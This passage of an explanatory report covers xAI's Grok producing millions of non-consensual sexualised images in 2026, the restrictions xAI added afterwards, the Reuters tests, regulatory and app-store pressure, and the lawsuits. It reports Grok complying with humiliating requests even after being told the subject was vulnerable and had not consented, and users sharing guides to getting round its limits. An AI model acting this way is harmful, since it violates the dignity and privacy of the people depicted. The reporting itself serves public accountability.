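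The estimate of 3 million depends more on CCDH's definition of "sexualised" than on chance. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It did not examine the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so the total includes invented people and users who wanted pictures of themselves. A picture like Musk's would count. The figure is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual images. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is also an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the swimwear pictures in it might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

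Conger and colleagues got a lower total by counting only women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is more than 8,000 an hour, broadly consistent with Oh's count. All these figures cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, not its separate app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material.

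### What xAI restricted

On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Paying customers are in theory easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

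AI Forensics found that verified users had requested 22% of Grok's images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The restriction therefore shut out the accounts behind most of the output, but it didn't change what Grok would make for the remaining users. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) also reported that non-subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in photographs.

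X announced broader limits on 14 January in a statement quoted by Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. They differed according to where a person used Grok:

| Where people use Grok | Limit on images of real people |
|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | No editing of photographs to show people in revealing clothing, in any country |
| Grok's public account and the Grok chat inside X | No images of people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, in countries where such images are illegal |
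| Grok's separate app and website | None of these limits |

The same day, Musk asked X users whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation", TechSpot reported.

### What tests found afterwards

On X, the limits had a clear effect. According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Charging for the tool would reduce the number of images but not necessarily that share, so xAI had probably added technical safeguards by the time it announced them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

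Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot itself, using clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often added that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
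| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The fall between the two rounds could be due to chance, given how few prompts there were. In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. One reporter in London submitted a photograph of a shy male colleague, said the colleague had been abused as a child, and asked for a more humiliating pose, which Grok produced. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven refusals in the whole experiment. In the other failures, it gave no response, an error message, or pictures of someone else.

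ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request. This is the best evidence that Grok's behaviour was not an industry-wide failure. The reporters made their intentions obvious, however, so the comparison doesn't show that the rivals were impossible to trick.

### A limit that changes at the border

The geoblock restricted some image requests based on the user's location, so a limit that the company could have applied everywhere applied only where the law required it. TechSpot reported that it applied in Britain because of a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. A user there who asked Grok on X for a bikini picture of a real person was told that it couldn't make "that kind of image". A user in a country without such a law could still get one, unless they asked Grok's public account to edit an image.

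Under this arrangement, protection depends on the user's country rather than the victim's. British law may stop a man in London from making such a picture of a woman in Leeds, but the geoblock would not stop a man in a country without a similar law. He could post the picture where her friends and colleagues would see it. X did not say which countries the geoblock covered, so a victim could not easily tell who could make such images of her.

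Limits that follow each country's law leave out whatever that law does not cover. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, which might fall under the US Take It Down Act. An American law aimed at those images may not cover a humiliating picture of a colleague in a bikini and covered in oil. AI Forensics argues that laws focused on sexually explicit images miss other harm, such as an altered photograph that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. It also objects that a European directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise sexual deepfakes only if someone makes them accessible to many people. That requirement would not cover a picture that stays in a private chat.

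There is a reasonable case for following local law, because applying the strictest country's rules everywhere would let one government decide what the whole world could make. That danger is serious for political speech but much smaller for images of this kind. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests in both Britain and the United States, and it is hard to name a legitimate use of Grok that would have suffered if xAI had refused them everywhere.

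### Which kinds of pressure worked

The people in the photographs could not respond by switching to another provider, but governments could block Grok for an entire country. Indonesia did so on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. X announced its broader limits three days later.

| Source of pressure | First action | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocks, 10–11 January 2026 | Blocks were temporary |
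| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Investigation, 12 January | Open, with no findings by 14 October |
| European Commission | Order to preserve documents, 8 January, then a formal investigation on 26 January | Undecided in early December |
| Apple and Google | Senators and campaigners asked them to remove Grok in January | Neither had removed it when CCDH published its estimate that month |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigation | Preliminary findings against xAI by June |
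| US states | Investigation by California, 14 January | Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sued in November and December |

The blocks were only part of the reason xAI restored limits. xAI had introduced its subscription rule before either block, after the European Commission's order and after Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he was open to banning X. Ofcom and California also opened investigations in the days before the second announcement. These pressures all carried the threat of lost access or large penalties. No regulator had yet ruled that xAI had broken the law.

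App stores could have acted just as quickly. Engadget noted that Apple and Google prohibited "nudifying" apps and had removed them when they came from other developers. Three US senators and 28 women's and other advocacy groups asked the two companies to act against Grok and X, but neither did. Smaller developers therefore faced stricter enforcement than xAI did.

Formal investigations have been far slower. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom also found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, a problem that X fixed and that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has made no finding that X broke its duties. If it decides there are reasonable grounds for such a finding, it will first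 issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have the service blocked.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X may also have had to send it a special risk report before launching Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to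 it. She also says that the US administration has put intense pressure on Europe to enforce the DSA less.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it had not yet enforced its existing law. But according to AI Forensics, the DSA does not cover Grok's separate website and apps. A ban on the tools themselves could reach them. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These rules came months after the Grok scandal, though they may prevent another.

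Victims also went to court. PBS reported that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for negligence in January over explicit deepfakes. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). By November, several people were suing over naked images that they say Grok made from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). Asato's case could matter most for other providers, because an order to change the model would protect more people than the one who sued.

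### Whether xAI left out safeguards to win users

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI, which SpaceX had renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. The states allege that Musk and his colleagues allowed sexual deepfakes to increase Grok's market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia alleges in its complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". New Mexico made similar claims on 1 December and also sued Musk personally. No court has ruled on these claims.

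If the allegation is true, xAI deliberately went without a limit that protected third parties because it expected to gain users, which goes further than letting competition wear the limit down. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes some of the evidence in Virginia's complaint. The complaint quotes xAI's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. It also cites xAI's launch promise to answer "spicy questions", and says that most major developers designed their products not to make sexualised images.

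xAI wrote the system prompt, so it is strong evidence that the company chose loose rules, but it doesn't show why. The launch slogan is weaker evidence because it dates from 2023, when Grok produced only text. Both suits draw heavily on news reports, so they don't independently confirm what former employees told the Washington Post about Musk's push for users' time. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March news report that Vergnolle cites. Internal documents could settle the question of motive if the cases get far enough for the states to obtain them.

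SpaceX Super Intelligence told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). That statement is hard to reconcile with the record, because twelve days passed between the apology on Grok's account and the subscription rule, and people could get the images without bypassing any restrictions.

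The states are relying on consumer protection law, which lets Virginia argue that X's January assurances misled the public, without having to prove that every image was illegal. This approach may also help the states avoid a dispute over Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what users post. It is unclear how the law applies when a company's own chatbot makes the image.

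But consumer law mainly protects customers. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, describes the case as seeking justice for Virginians with X accounts who believed the company's assurances. A woman whose photograph someone else posted may not have an account. A claim based on misleading promises would also be harder to bring against a provider that had never promised safeguards.

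Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico is seeking $5,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The total penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how many violations a court accepts. The states also want the companies to give up profits and change their practices, which would do more to restore a minimum standard than a fine that SpaceX could treat as a business expense.

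### Whether the limits held through 2026

The restrictions on X reduced the number of public images, but Grok as a whole remained easy to misuse. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some were photorealistic and others stylised. Users had learned to describe intimate scenes indirectly, and they openly shared guides to getting round the limits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. The images could have been made before June, so they are stronger evidence of poor moderation than of how often Grok still complied.

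Canada's privacy commissioner came closest to an official finding about the safeguards. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) summarises the commissioner's preliminary conclusions that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper protection from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. In November, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make non-consensual sexual images and advised users on how to get round its moderation. These allegations have yet to be proved, and none of the later evidence comes from a repeat of the Reuters test, so it is impossible to say how much Grok's refusals improved after January.

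Law has only partly made up for the missing minimum standard. Britain's law led to a specific block on X, and the threat of penalties or lost access probably hastened the wider restrictions. Even immediate restrictions would have come too late for people already depicted. CCDH's estimate covers only images that Grok posted before or around the time of the subscription rule. Of the sexualised images of children in its sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.
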